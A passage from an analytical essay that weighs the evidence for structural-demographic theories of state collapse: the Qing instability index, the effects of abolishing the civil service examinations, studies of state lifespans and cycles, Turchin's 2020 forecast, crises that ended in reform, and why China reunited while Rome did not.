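Orlandi and colleagues collected 57 internal conflicts from existing catalogues of wars. They counted each year of each conflict as one "instability-year", so two revolts that both lasted from 1850 to 1852 add six. They then added up the instability-years in each of the 28 decades from 1640 to 1910 and ran a linear regression, which finds the straight line that best predicts one quantity from another.

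The adjusted R² was 0.5, so the index accounts for about half of the variation in instability between decades. None of its three parts, alone or in pairs, accounted for as much. The team also tried to predict each decade's instability from conditions ten years earlier, including the number of internal wars already under way. The previous decade's index was the strongest predictor, and this lagged model fitted better than the same-decade model. Among the other factors, only past internal war had a significant effect, while droughts, famines and foreign wars did not.

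The lag is the most valuable part of the result, because an index that merely reflected the damage from revolts should rise with them or after them. But an index can rise before revolts without causing them, and several features of the data make the evidence weaker than it appears.

Both the index and the number of revolts were low early in the dynasty and high later, so any quantity that grew over the same period would show some correlation with revolt, even if it had nothing to do with politics. Including the wars of the previous decade in the regressions partly protects against this, but the regressions contain no simple time trend for comparison. The 28 decades are also closer to a single case than to 28 separate tests, because they cover one long rise in pressure and one great wave of revolts.

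Many of the decade values are also estimates. Where records were missing, Orlandi and colleagues filled the gap with LOESS, which fits a smooth curve to nearby known points. The curve normally uses points on both sides of the gap, so an estimate for 1840 may contain information from the 1850s. This is a serious drawback in a test of whether the index can predict revolts a decade ahead. Smoothing also makes neighbouring decades look more alike than they were.

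Revolt and the index also affect each other. The court ran a deficit partly because it was fighting rebels, so the index for the 1850s and 1860s includes some of the unrest it is supposed to explain. This matters less for the years before 1850, which the theory depends on most.

### Population counts twice

Population appears in two of the index's three factors, so if it doubles while farmland and degrees stay the same, the index quadruples. Any error in the population figures is also squared. If China had 150 million people in 1700 instead of 125 million, population's contribution to the rise in the index by 1850 would be about 7 instead of about 10.

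An error of this size is quite possible. Deng and Shengmin (2019), in *China's extraordinary population expansion and its determinants during the qing period, 1644-1911*, describe an energetic dispute over how the population could have grown so fast and whether to believe the figures at all. They report that it grew fourfold between about 1750 and 1850. If it reached 400 million by 1850, it was about 100 million in 1750, yet Orlandi and colleagues give a figure of 200 million for 1766. No population doubles in sixteen years by births alone, so at least one of these figures must be far from correct.

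Using population per degree to measure elite competition also assumes that the number of would-be officials grew in step with the population, but the number of candidates at the metropolitan examination barely changed. It was 5,993 in 1742 and 6,000 in both 1850 and 1890. Since the number of degrees fell from 310 to 209 between 1742 and 1850, candidates per degree rose by about half. The population doubled between 1766 and 1850, so the number of people per degree roughly tripled over a similar period. Population per degree therefore probably exaggerates the competition at the highest level of the examinations.

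Much of the crowding occurred at the lower levels of the examinations, where the provinces limited how many men could go on to Beijing. In Shandong and Sichuan, the number of candidates for the provincial examination tripled between the mid-eighteenth and the late nineteenth century, but the number of degrees did not increase. A count of men stuck at the lower levels would test the theory better than population per *jinshi*, but no reliable yearly series exists.

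The article also gives inconsistent dates for land per head. In the text, it falls from 7.87 *mu* in 1736 to 2.78 in 1851, but the accompanying table gives the same two values for 1600 and 1887. The difference matters because Orlandi and colleagues argue that the pressure on land eased late in the nineteenth century, after war had reduced the population. If the lowest value belongs to 1887, the easing had hardly begun by then. The text also contains two small errors that change little by themselves. It gives the pass rate for 1691 as 6.4 percent, though 154 out of 2,500 is 6.2 percent, and it calls the growth from 125 million to 400 million fourfold, though it is 3.2-fold.

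### Drought and foreign war

Orlandi and colleagues argue that the Qing had already survived plenty of the bad weather and foreign pressure that many historians blame for its fall. A major drought in the 1720s did not lead to a large revolt. In the eighteenth century the state kept public granaries across the country and could feed people through a bad harvest. But when the Qianlong emperor ordered relief in the province around Beijing in 1792, he found that officials had greatly overstated the grain in store and had nothing to give. After that, famines became harder to contain. One in northern China between 1876 and 1879 killed an estimated 9 to 13 million people.

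This account sensibly explains why the same drought can be harmless in one century and disastrous in another. The regression adds less than it seems to, because it uses totals for all of China, comparing the number of places that reported drought or famine in each decade with the number of revolts. A drought in the north would not have driven farmers in the far south, where the Taiping Rebellion began, to rebel. Finding the effect of drought would require data on particular districts in particular years. With only 28 observations, the regression could also easily miss a moderate effect.

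The test of foreign war has a different flaw. Orlandi and colleagues count 55 external conflicts the same way as the internal ones, so a year of successful conquest in Central Asia weighs as much as a year of defeat by Britain. The early Qing fought many wars and mostly won them. From 1839, fewer of its opponents were weak, and it lost badly. If defeat weakened the dynasty, a count of war years would miss that effect.

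Foreign war also affects the index. Orlandi and colleagues say that unsuccessful wars after 1830 did much to increase the fiscal strain. When the regression includes both the index and foreign war, it counts any harm that the wars did through the treasury as an effect of the index. The regression can show that foreign war had no detectable effect beyond its effect on the index, but not that it had no effect.

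The order of events does not settle the question either. Internal revolts were increasing before the foreign wars of the nineteenth century, as the theory predicts, and British naval power played no part in the White Lotus revolt. But the largest revolt, the Taiping Rebellion, began eight years after Britain defeated the Qing in the First Opium War and imposed the Treaty of Nanking.

A shortage of silver is another possible cause. Opium imports drained silver from China, and prices fell. Orlandi and colleagues cite research that links revolts in Qing China to disruptions in the silver supply, and they include the shortage in their account of the state's finances, but their regressions leave it out.

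### The sixty-year gap

The index peaked between 1840 and 1850, and the dynasty fell in 1912. In their discussion, Orlandi and colleagues extend the peak to 1890, which shortens the gap but doesn't match their own results. The theory allows for some delay between high pressure and collapse, but more than sixty years is a long delay, and by then two of the three pressures had eased, according to the team's own account. War had reduced the population. The pass rate at the metropolitan examination had recovered to 5.5 percent by 1890. The court had also given more of the highest provincial posts to Han Chinese, who had resented the advantages of the ruling Manchus. The Manchu share of governor-generalships fell from 35.9 percent before the Taiping Rebellion to 27 percent after it.

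The regression cannot explain the gap because it predicts instability-years, not the fall of the dynasty. The Taiping Rebellion adds 15 instability-years to the data even though the Qing survived it, while the revolution that removed them lasted four months and adds two at most. A model could therefore predict instability-years well and still be of little use for predicting when a dynasty will end.

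Orlandi and colleagues offer two explanations for the delay. The Qing were very resilient in the mid-century wars, but those wars strengthened military leaders who kept much of the surplus for themselves and hindered the court's plans for industry. The weakened state then could not withstand new foreign challengers. Japan defeated it in 1895 and took Taiwan. In 1911 a plan to nationalise local railways and hand control of them to foreign banks set off protests in Sichuan, and the attempt to suppress them helped start the Wuchang uprising.

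This account is plausible, and its first part describes a real internal cause that took effect after a long delay. But the index includes neither the power of regional commanders nor the strength of foreign states. The index best supports the theory as an explanation of the rebellions of the 1850s and 1860s. Orlandi and colleagues explain the fall itself with a narrative in which foreign pressure is essential.

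They compare the Qing with the Romanovs, who ruled Russia from 1613 to 1917. Russia's population grew from under 5 million to over 60 million by 1860, its peasants became shorter, and it too had a surplus of frustrated elites. Yet it had no nineteenth-century civil war like the Taiping Rebellion. Tsar Alexander II's government introduced major reforms in the 1860s, and the dynasty lasted until the First World War. High pressure evidently did not determine whether a state would break down at once. Both dynasties fell during a contest with other great powers.

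### The men who failed

Hong Xiuquan, who led the Taiping Rebellion, had failed the civil service examinations four times, and his cousin Hong Rengan, another leader, had failed five times. According to Orlandi and colleagues, almost all of the highest-ranking Taiping leaders had failed repeatedly, while their followers included poor farmers, miners and charcoal burners. The theory predicts this combination of failed examination candidates and poor commoners.

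The fact that rebel leaders had failed the examinations is, on its own, limited evidence that blocked ambition leads to revolt. About two million men registered for each round of the local examination, and only about 30,000, or 1.5 percent, could pass, so almost any educated man in nineteenth-century China who was not an official had probably failed an examination. A rebellion needs people who can write orders and keep accounts, so its leaders would usually have been failed candidates even if failure had not made them rebel. Religion also mattered in the case of the Taiping leader Hong Xiuquan, who had come to believe that he was the younger brother of Jesus. Testing whether blocked ambition leads to revolt would require comparing places where men's prospects changed by different amounts.

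### When the examinations ended

On 2 September 1905 the Qing court abolished the civil service examinations, which had existed for 1,300 years. *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability* (Bai and Jia, 2016) uses this decision to test whether men who had lost their chance of joining the elite turned to revolution.

Each of China's 262 prefectures (districts below the province) had a quota of men who could pass the local examination. Men who passed joined the gentry and were exempt from tax and corporal punishment. The quotas were crude. Most counties had 8, 12, 15 or 20 places, with a few more for the prefecture as a whole, and the government rarely revised the quotas as the population changed. Two similar prefectures could therefore offer quite different chances of passing. Qingzhou and Xuzhou, for example, both covered about 17,000 square kilometres and had about 4 million people. But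 Qingzhou had eleven counties and Xuzhou eight, so Qingzhou had 51 places per million people and Xuzhou 42 (Bai and Jia 2015, the full draft of the article).

When the examinations ended, men in prefectures with more places per head had more to lose. Bai and Jia compare how participation in revolution changed after 1905 in prefectures with many places and in those with few. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. In simplified form, their equation is:

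R(p,t) = β × ln(q(p)) × Post(t) + λ(p) + γ(t) + controls

R is 1 if anyone from prefecture p joined a revolutionary group in year t, and 0 otherwise. q is the prefecture's quota, in places per million people, and Post is 1 in 1905 and 1906 and 0 before. λ removes lasting differences between prefectures, and γ removes anything that affected the whole country in the same year. β is then the extra increase in revolutionary activity after the abolition in prefectures with higher quotas.

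Bai and Jia used the lists of six revolutionary groups to identify the home prefectures of 1,277 people who were members between 1900 and 1906. With the full set of controls, β is 0.11. A one-standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of places per head, about a doubling of places per head, raised the chance that a prefecture produced a revolutionary in a given year by 7.7 percentage points after the abolition. This is a large effect compared with the average chance of about 16 percent over the whole period. The same increase was associated with a rise of about 5 percentage points in the chance of an early uprising in 1911, about a third of the average.

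The timing supports their interpretation, since prefectures with high and low quotas showed no difference in trend before September 1905. Bai and Jia also checked whether high-quota prefectures were more rebellious in general. They found no link between quotas and the Boxer Rebellion of 1899 to 1901, a violent movement against foreigners and Christians whose participants were mostly landless peasants.

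Prefectures with high quotas could still have differed in some other way that began to matter only in 1905, so Bai and Jia looked for variation in the quotas that had nothing to do with politics. One source was the number of small rivers, because counties tended to form around them and every county received some places. The other was a short-lived change in examination success before 1425, when the state first set regional quotas. Using these sources as instruments more than doubled the estimate, to 0.29. This makes the direction of the effect more credible but leaves its size uncertain.

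They also tested other explanations. Prefectures that sent more students to Japan, where many met revolutionary ideas, produced more revolutionaries, but this was equally true before and after 1905. Men who already held higher degrees do not seem to have driven the change. Quotas mattered less where people spoke several dialects, perhaps because organising was harder there.

The evidence is limited in several ways. The largest group, the Chinese Revolutionary Alliance, was founded only weeks before the abolition on 2 September 1905, so the effects of the two events are hard to separate. A quarter of the members who joined it that year did so before the abolition. The membership lists end in 1906, five years before the revolution, and the result for 1911 has no earlier period for comparison. The data record where the revolutionaries came from but not whether they had sat an examination. Even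 if all 1,277 had, they would be fewer than one in a thousand of the two million men who registered for each round. Disappointment may have made revolution more attractive, but very few of the disappointed men joined these groups.

Bai and Jia's result supports one claim of structural-demographic theory, that blocked ambition leads to revolt, better than anything in the Qing index does. But it doesn't fit well with the way Orlandi and colleagues measure elite competition. By their logic, the prefectures with the fewest places per head should have been the most prone to revolt. Yet after the Qing abolished the examinations in 1905, the prefectures with the most places became more revolutionary, because men there had lost the most. A shortage of places didn't make a prefecture more likely to join the Boxers either. Long odds may be tolerable while a man can try again, as he could in the Qing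 examinations at any age. If so, the number of failed candidates is a poor measure of danger unless they also have reason to give up hope.

*The Making of Bad Gentry* (2022) gives another explanation for why abolishing the examinations led to unrest. Local elites collected extra taxes to pay for public works. While the examinations existed, the state could bar corrupt elites from rising further, which gave them a reason to behave. The abolition removed this reason, and protests against local elites became more common in prefectures where the prospects of promotion had been better. In this account, the unrest came from taxpayers angry at the gentry, not from frustrated would-be officials. Both could have happened at once, but the candidates' disappointment better explains why revolutionary membership jumped within months of the abolition, since misgovernment would have taken longer to provoke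 people.

*Did the End of China's Examination System Spur Its Revolution?*, Jia's short summary of the research, says that abolishing the exams hastened the dynasty's fall. That is likely, but comparing prefectures cannot show by how much, because the method removes whatever affected the whole country at once. The abolition also had a partly foreign cause. Reformers had wanted modern schools for years, and Japan's victory over Russia in 1905 persuaded the court that it could not wait. The court was trying to catch up with its rivals, but abolishing the exams took away the hopes of men who had spent years preparing to serve it.

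## Do empires decay with age, and do they do it in cycles?

The Qing records show pressures building before a wave of revolts, but one dynasty is not enough to tell whether empires in general weaken with age or fall at regular intervals. An empire ages if it becomes more likely to end the longer it lasts. If empires tend to collapse at about the same age, they must also be ageing, because their risk of collapse is low at first and high near that age. But the risk can also rise with age while empires collapse at very different ages.

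### Constant risk and rising risk

In one hypothetical group of 100 new states, a quarter of the surviving states end in every 50-year period, however old they are. In a second group of 100, 10 percent end in the first 50 years, then 20 percent of the survivors in the next 50, then 30 percent, and 40 percent in every period after that.

| Years since founding | States left under constant risk | States left under rising risk |
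|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75 | 90 |
| 100 | 56 | 72 |
| 150 | 42 | 50 |
| 200 | 32 | 30 |
| 250 | 24 | 18 |
| 300 | 18 | 11 |

If the risk of collapse doesn't change with age, a state that has lasted 200 years is just as likely to survive another 50 as a new state is to survive its first 50. Statisticians call such lifespans memoryless, and their distribution is exponential.

After 200 years the two groups are almost the same size. They differ most in the first 50 years, when 25 states end in one group and 10 in the other. A test for ageing therefore depends heavily on how many short-lived states the dataset includes, and historians are most likely to overlook those states.

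### What the lifespans show

Samuel Arbesman's *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011) used dates that the political scientist Rein Taagepera had compiled for 41 empires between about 3000 BCE and 600 CE. Arbesman found that their lifespans, which averaged about 220 years, fit a constant risk of ending, whatever the empire's age. Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* reprints the data. Eighteen of the 41 empires (44 percent) lasted a century or less, eight of the remaining 23 (35 percent) ended in their second century, and six of the remaining 15 (40 percent) ended in their third. These shares show no upward trend over the three centuries.

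However, the list has fewer short-lived empires than a constant risk would predict. About eight of the 41 should have ended within 50 years, but only two did. Either new empires had some protection, or the compilers left out those that fell quickly. The Chinese entry suggests the second explanation. It gives "Ch'in" 290 years, which must include much of the Han period, because the Qin dynasty lasted only 14 years.

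In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues reached a different result with 324 states that existed between 2000 BCE and 1800 CE. They used survival analysis, which calculates, for each age, what share of the states that reached it ended soon afterwards. The risk of ending rose steeply over the first two centuries and then levelled off. According to the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025), by members of the team, the same pattern appeared in a second database of 291 states. It also remained when they left out dynasties, which often end early because of family disputes.

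Old states may keep weakening even after the average risk levels off. If some states are fragile from the start and others sturdy, the fragile ones end first and the survivors are mostly sturdy. The average risk can then stay flat even while each survivor grows weaker. If each state's risk were constant, this sorting would make the average fall with age. The earlier rise, if it is real, therefore means that at least some states became more vulnerable.

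Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, found no such rise among 168 empires. Their average lifespan was 298 years and their median was 210, close to the 207 expected for that average if the risk is constant. Lifespans did not differ significantly from the exponential curve that a constant risk produces, though Ciliberti acknowledges that this does not prove the curve is right. The test is also lenient, because he set the curve's average from the same data he was testing. His list includes several empires that lasted only a few years, such as the Third Reich and Queen Zenobia's kingdom of Palmyra.

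The three studies disagree mainly about young states. None of them finds that a 400-year-old empire is in more danger than a 200-year-old one. Only Harper's *A Survivorship Pattern of Civilizations and Its Consequences* points that way. It reports that civilisations between 3000 BCE and 1000 CE had survival curves like those of humans, with most deaths coming late in life. But the beginning and end of a civilisation are much harder to date than those of a state.

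### What counts as a state, and as its end

*The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp 2024) describes how Luke Kemp, one of Scheffer's co-authors, built the larger of the team's two datasets. To qualify as a state, a polity had to rule more than one city and have institutions that could work without the ruler's charisma. Both requirements are reasonable, but the second would probably exclude a conqueror's realm that fell apart when he died, so it tends to remove short-lived states.

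Kemp also left out 30 polities because their dates or statehood were too uncertain. Two of them, Elam in ancient Iran and the Venetian Empire, are among the five longest-lived in Ciliberti's data. *Why civilizations collapse* (2024), a medieval history website's account of the study, explains that the team considered Venice a city-state. Removing long-lived states makes the risk at high ages look greater than it was. Both choices therefore bias the result towards ageing, though nobody has shown by how much.

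The meaning of an "ending" varies even more. In Kemp's dataset, it can be the collapse of a whole society, a coup that brings in a new ruling family, or Rome's change from a republic to an empire. The end of the Byzantine Empire could be dated to 1453, when the Ottomans took Constantinople, to 1204, when crusaders did, or to the seventh century, when the empire lost much of its territory to the Arabs. Scheffer's team ran its analysis with both early and late dates, which helps more with uncertainty about when an event happened than with disagreement over which event counts as the ending.

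Arbesman lists Byzantium as lasting 350 years. Ciliberti counts it as a single state that lasted more than a thousand, although many families held its throne, but he counts each Chinese dynasty separately. If he treated China the same way, a dozen or so middling lifespans would become a few very long ones. When a change of dynasty counts as an ending, the data measure how long a family keeps the throne. The empire itself may pass to the next family intact, or very nearly so, as China did in 1644.

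China also shows that a pattern of lifespans can easily suggest ageing even when a constant risk of collapse would explain it. Chi Xu, another co-author, says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* that Chinese dynasties had an upper limit of about 300 years, and connects this to the general pattern of ageing. But Wang's 49 dynasties lasted 70 years on average. If they had all faced a constant risk, each would have had only a 1.4 percent chance of passing 300 years, and fewer than one would be expected to do so.

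Better evidence of ageing would show states weakening before they fell. A system close to a tipping point tends to recover more slowly from small disturbances, an effect called critical slowing down. The BBC article reports this effect among early farmers in Neolithic Europe and the Pueblo peoples of the American Southwest. Both populations took longer to recover from droughts and other shocks shortly before a collapse. Neither group was an empire, and Scheffer told the magazine Resource, in *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), that comparable data do not exist for most premodern states. Resource also notes that lifespans alone do not show why states ended.

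### Rising costs and shrinking territory

Joseph Tainter, an anthropologist, proposed one reason why empires might age. They solve problems by adding officials, rules and garrisons, each addition brings less benefit than the one before, and eventually the costs exceed the benefits. Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, turn this idea into an equation for an empire's territory, x:

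dx/dt = rx(1 − e^(αt))

Here r is the rate at which the empire would grow without the burden, and t is the number of years before or after its peak, so it is negative during the rise. The term e^(αt) is the burden of administration, which grows at rate α. Long before the peak, the burden is close to zero and the empire grows at a rate close to r. At the peak it reaches 1 and growth stops, and afterwards the empire shrinks. The burden depends only on time, so it keeps growing even as the empire shrinks. The equation therefore produces one rise and one decline, with no recovery or cycle.

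Roman and colleagues fit the curve to 14 empires and look for signs of the burden in three of them. For Britain, they use the size of the Colonial Service, which grew from about 1,000 officers in 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954. That is 5 to 7 percent a year, close to the 7 percent the curve implies. They use state spending for the Qing and the square root of economic output for Nazi Germany. Because they could choose a different measure for each empire, finding one that grows at about the right rate is a weak test.

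They also smooth out sudden losses of territory, on the grounds that these probably reflect how people kept records. One example is the Portuguese Empire's loss of 90 percent of its area between 1820 and 1822, but Brazil did declare independence in 1822. Sudden losses would distinguish a revolt or a conquest from gradual decay, so removing them favours the model. The curve also fits Nazi Germany and Napoleonic France, which enemy armies destroyed. If it fits them as well as it fits the Mughals, a good fit is little help in judging whether an empire fell from internal causes.

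Ciliberti's data even suggest that empires don't generally decay with age. He measures an empire's size by counting the modern countries it covered. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to about one and a half times their initial size and stayed there until they ended. Only the longer-lived ones shrank noticeably first. He infers that most collapses were more likely caused by a rare outside shock, such as a massive invasion or a climate crisis. That doesn't follow, because an empire can hold its territory while its governors keep the taxes they collect. Whether territory is stable or shrinking, it is a poor measure of an empire's internal health.

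### The case for regular cycles

The main evidence for regular cycles concerns populations. Turchin surveyed historical and archaeological data from several parts of the world and found population swings lasting roughly two to three centuries, which he attributes to delayed feedback. He and Korotayev tested this mechanism by checking whether population affects later changes in internal war, and vice versa. They found effects in both directions in records from England, China and the Roman Empire. This is stronger evidence than the spacing of the peaks because it does not require the intervals to be equal.

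Regular intervals are harder to establish, because a 250-year cycle rarely repeats often enough within one society. *Secular Cycles* covers two cycles each for England, France, Rome and Russia, so there is only one interval between population peaks for each. Turchin's database of American political violence covers 230 years and contains one long wave.

The population figures are another weakness. For periods before modern censuses, historians estimate population from tax registers, abandoned villages and similar traces, and then fill the gaps. In 1927 the statistician Eugen Slutsky showed that averaging neighbouring values in a series of random numbers produces smooth waves that look like business cycles. Smoothing a population series reconstructed from scattered points can create waves in the same way. This probably does not explain the largest swings, such as the collapse after the Black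 Death, but it could make the smaller ones look more regular than they were.

The dates of the phases are also flexible, as Alexander's alternative dates for the English cycles show. If cycles can last anywhere from 120 to 450 years and historians can move the boundaries by several decades, few sequences of events would count against the theory.

The sharpest statistical challenge to the idea that Chinese dynasties decay with age comes from *Here today, gone tomorrow*, by Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg. It finds that the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 ended at a constant rate, however long they had already lasted, with a half-life of ten years. It concludes that accumulated social, political or economic tensions had no effect. The constant rate is surprising, because emperors should have become likelier to die as they aged. But the conclusion goes too far, because most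 reigns are too short to reveal a strain that builds over two centuries. To detect it, one would have to compare the early emperors of each dynasty with the late ones.

Defenders of the theory have a good answer to the irregular lifespans. Bennett (2022), in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, simulated the large states of Europe, Asia and North Africa from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. All the farming states in his model have the same birth rate and the same internal weakness, which is that their warrior elite multiplies until it fills 85 percent of the positions available to it in some region, and then civil war splits the state in two. Small states that started with a low population and had no neighbours would all collapse after about 500 years. Their successor states would last only about 200 years, because they start with more people.

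This regularity disappears once the simulated states have neighbours. Rivals annex 70 percent of the states before their internal crisis arrives, and lifespans vary widely. An internal process can therefore run at a predictable pace in every state without being visible in a list of dates. The simulation cannot show that real states had such a process, since Bennett built it in, but the model does account for 73 percent of the variation in where large states existed over the whole period.

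Bennett's results also suggest that a state's size affects how it ends. The largest simulated empires all fell from within, because few rivals were strong enough to invade them. Conquering more land did little to postpone the crisis, because the elite in the old core kept multiplying and hardly any of its members moved to the new provinces. When Bennett let more than 0.01 percent of them move each year, the model no longer produced the right number of states.

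### Cold, disease and invasion

Swings in population and order could also have causes outside the state. The geographer David Zhang and colleagues compared reconstructed temperatures with the wars of the past thousand years in China. They found that wars, population losses and changes of dynasty were concentrated in cold phases. They argue that cold shortened the growing season, harvests fell, and hungry people fought or migrated. If cold phases returned every century or two, they could produce something like a dynastic cycle without any delayed feedback inside the state.

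Climate can also explain why distant countries often had trouble at the same time. The populations of Spain and the Czech lands, for example, peaked together twice. Internal cycles alone would not keep the two in step. Ecologists have found that shared weather can synchronise separate animal populations even when each has its own internal cycle. Simultaneous crises are therefore evidence of a common outside influence, but not evidence against internal cycles.

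Cold weather alone is not enough to bring down an empire. The Qing restored order in China by 1681, during one of the coldest periods of the millennium, and the regressions on later Qing history found no separate effect of drought or famine. Tim Kohler, an archaeologist and co-author of the ageing study, argues in the Washington State University article that droughts and catastrophes are often "just triggers", whose effect depends on a society's internal condition.

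For epidemics, that is only partly true. The Black Death killed a large share of the population in England, France and Egypt, and the monarchies of all three outlived it by more than a century. In the Americas, diseases new to the continent helped destroy the Aztec and Inca empires when both were only about a century old. Smallpox struck the Aztec capital in 1520, during the war with the Spanish, and the city fell the following year. An epidemic, probably smallpox, killed the Inca ruler Huayna Capac before the Spanish arrived, and his sons fought a civil war over the succession. That dispute was an internal weakness, but it is hard to believe that either empire would have fallen in those years if Europeans had not come.

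Invasion is the hardest cause to separate from ageing. An old empire may be easier to conquer because its army has decayed, or because it has grown rich and its neighbours have had time to learn how to fight it. In the second case, the risk rises with age even if nothing inside the empire gets worse. Survival analysis can't be used to distinguish the two cases, because it uses only the dates when states began and ended. Kemp wants to add the causes of each ending to his dataset. Until someone does, the rise in risk over the first two centuries is evidence that states became more vulnerable, but not that they decayed from within.

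### The forecast for 2020

Most tests of these theories use events that their authors already knew about. The best-known exception is Turchin's 2010 prediction that the following decade would probably bring growing instability in the United States and western Europe. He measured American hardship, competition within the elite and the weakness of the state up to 2010, combined them into a political stress index, and projected the index forward.

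*Age of Discord II*, a page on Turchin's website, describes the data behind this work. He measured elite competition by the size of the largest fortunes and the cost of an elite education, both relative to the median income, and by political polarisation in Congress. His record of violence contains 1,590 riots, lynchings, terrorist attacks and similar events between 1780 and 2010. It shows a long wave of instability in the second half of the nineteenth century and a shorter oscillation with peaks around 1870, 1920 and 1970.

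Turchin and Korotayev published an assessment of the forecast in August 2020. They used an international archive of political events to count anti-government demonstrations and riots in the United States, Britain and several other western European countries. Both had risen sharply over the decade in every country they examined. Turchin's forecast, published in advance, was right about the direction of change.

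A sceptic could still object that anyone who knew American violence had peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970 could have predicted 2020 by adding fifty years, without any theory of elites. That rule is not reliable either, since there was no peak around 1820. The measure also changed, because Turchin's historical series counts events in which at least one person died, whereas the assessment counts demonstrations and riots, most of which kill nobody. The forecast of "growing instability" could cover anything from more frequent marches to civil war, and it came just after a financial crisis that had given many people reasons to protest.

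The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison. Protest also increased in the 2010s in places with very different economies and governments, from the Arab countries to Hong Kong. A correct forecast that specific countries with low pressure would stay calm would have been much better evidence for the theory. The success supports the theory a little, and supports any other theory that predicted a turbulent decade about equally.

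Accounts of the forecast have also grown more dramatic. *Crises Averted* (Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025), which Turchin co-wrote, describes it as a prediction that 2020 would bring "a host of crises throughout the Global North". Turchin is now more cautious on his website. He writes that recurring patterns do not determine a single outcome, that reforms can reduce the pressure, and that his American series ends around 2010 and should be interpreted within that limit. He says the purpose is to identify warning signs, "not to announce an unavoidable repetition of the Civil War".

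### A rival forecast

In *Using AI to model future societal instability* (2025), the Oxford researchers Zeng, Blank and Schroeder compare the United States, Sweden, India and China. They argue that governments will struggle for a different reason: they have promised pensions and health care to a growing number of old people, while the working-age share of the population, which pays most of the taxes, is shrinking. If a government borrows to cover the gap, interest takes up more and more of its budget, until lenders demand higher rates or refuse to lend.

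They use projections in which the working-age share of China's population falls by about 15 percentage points from its peak in 2010 to 2050, compared with about four points in the United States and two in Sweden and India. They therefore expect a spending crisis in China and milder social tensions elsewhere. The American figure is uncertain because it depends on immigration, and another official projection shows the country's working-age population growing slightly.

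Zeng and colleagues agree with Turchin that growing inequality leads to political tension and that the rise of populism has been destabilising. Both forecasts also include fiscal strain. They differ most clearly over China. Turchin found it reassuring that fewer young Chinese were entering the labour market each year, because fewer would compete for good positions. Zeng and colleagues see the same decline as the main danger, because it leaves fewer taxpayers. It should become clear over the next few decades which effect matters more.

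The Oxford forecast contains no cycle. Its model is mostly linear, and an ageing population does not restore its own tax base the way a medieval collapse restored the supply of land. If Zeng and colleagues are right, fiscal strain can weaken a modern state without the population growth that drives cycles in Turchin's theory, and without any mechanism that later relieves the strain.

### Crises that ended in reform

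Hoyer and colleagues examine four societies in which the usual pressures built up and unrest began, but the state did not break down: the early Roman Republic, England in the first half of the nineteenth century, Russia under Alexander II and the United States in the Progressive Era, around 1900.

In each case the elite gave something up. Roman plebeians repeatedly withdrew from the city and refused to fight until the patricians let them elect their own officials. From 367 BCE, plebeians could also hold the consulship, the highest office. The English Parliament widened the vote in 1832 and in 1846 repealed the tariffs that had kept bread expensive for the benefit of landowners. Alexander II freed the serfs in 1861. American governments began to regulate large companies and, from 1913, to tax high incomes. Hoyer and colleagues note that some of these societies also relieved the pressure by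 exploiting colonies or violently suppressing dissent.

Such escapes are rare. The team had earlier collected 168 historical crises and scored each by how many of 15 possible outcomes it involved. The scores varied widely, and the crises ranged from an uprising or a palace coup to disasters such as the French Wars of Religion, in which more than three million people died from violence, hunger and disease. Hoyer and colleagues compare the pattern to a ginkgo leaf, because societies enter a crisis along a narrow stem of similar pressures and leave it along many paths. They acknowledge that structural-demographic theory does not predict what form a crisis will take or how severe it will be.

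Hartley (2024), in *State Crisis Theory*, finds the same range of possible endings to crises across five separate schools of research: reform, entrenchment (where the elite strengthens the state and refuses to change), prolonged civil conflict or collapse. Hartley also argues that crises have different causes when scarcity is worsening than when a society is growing richer. If so, a theory based on farmers running out of land may explain little about unrest in an industrial economy.

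These findings rule out the strongest version of the theory, in which enough pressure guarantees a breakdown. The weaker claim that high pressure makes serious turmoil likely survives, but it is harder to refute because reform, repression and civil war would all be consistent with it. The four cases also cannot show that reform is a dependable remedy, because Hoyer and colleagues chose them for their good outcomes. Other governments tried to reform and fell anyway, as the Qing did after abolishing the examinations.

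Some of the successes did not last. Rome's settlement held for more than two centuries before civil wars destroyed the Republic. Russia abolished serfdom in 1861 but had a revolution in 1905 and another in 1917 that removed the dynasty. Turchin thinks the pressures that American reformers had relieved began to build again in the 1970s.

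## Why China reunited and Rome did not

A theory of decay can explain why an empire breaks up, but not why it reunites. In Turchin and Korotayev's equations, order returns after every collapse, but the equations have only one population and one treasury, so the state that recovers is always the same size as the one that failed. But population and harvests can recover just as well in a region divided among several kingdoms, as they did in western Europe.

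### How much of the time, and how many of the people

Two thousand years ago, Rome and Han China were similar empires at opposite ends of Eurasia. Scheidel (2007), in *From the ‘Great Convergence’ to the ‘First Great Divergence’*, notes that each held about 4 million square kilometres and that together they ruled perhaps half of humanity. After similar internal decay, each lost its older half to foreign conquerors (the west in Europe, the north in China), while a traditional court survived in the other half. Rulers in both regions tried to restore the old empire in the sixth century, but lasting unity returned only in China.

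Estimates of how long China was united depend on how much land a dynasty must hold, and how firmly, to count as having united it. By the count that Scheidel uses, one government held all the territory of the Qin empire at its largest for 936 of 2,220 years, or 42 percent. Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues (2023), in *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis*, give 1,142 of the 2,132 years from 221 BCE to 1911, or 54 percent. Ko and colleagues cite a count of 1,418 years for the same period, or 67 percent. The lands that Rome held in 14 CE were under one government for about 18 percent of the last two thousand years, and never in the last sixteen centuries.

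Population shares show the same contrast. In *Escape from Rome*, Scheidel finds that a single power dominated East Asia in 68 percent of the years between 220 BCE and 1875. In Europe, rival powers balanced one another in 98 percent of the years from 1500 to 2000. Neither the Persian Empire in the fifth century BCE nor the Ottomans two thousand years later ruled more than 30 percent of the people in the area of the Roman Empire. Scheidel concludes that Rome's success was more unusual than the later failures to repeat it.

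### One dangerous frontier

Ko and colleagues attribute the difference to the cost of defence. In their model, an army's cost rises with the square of its strength, and its strength declines with distance from the capital.

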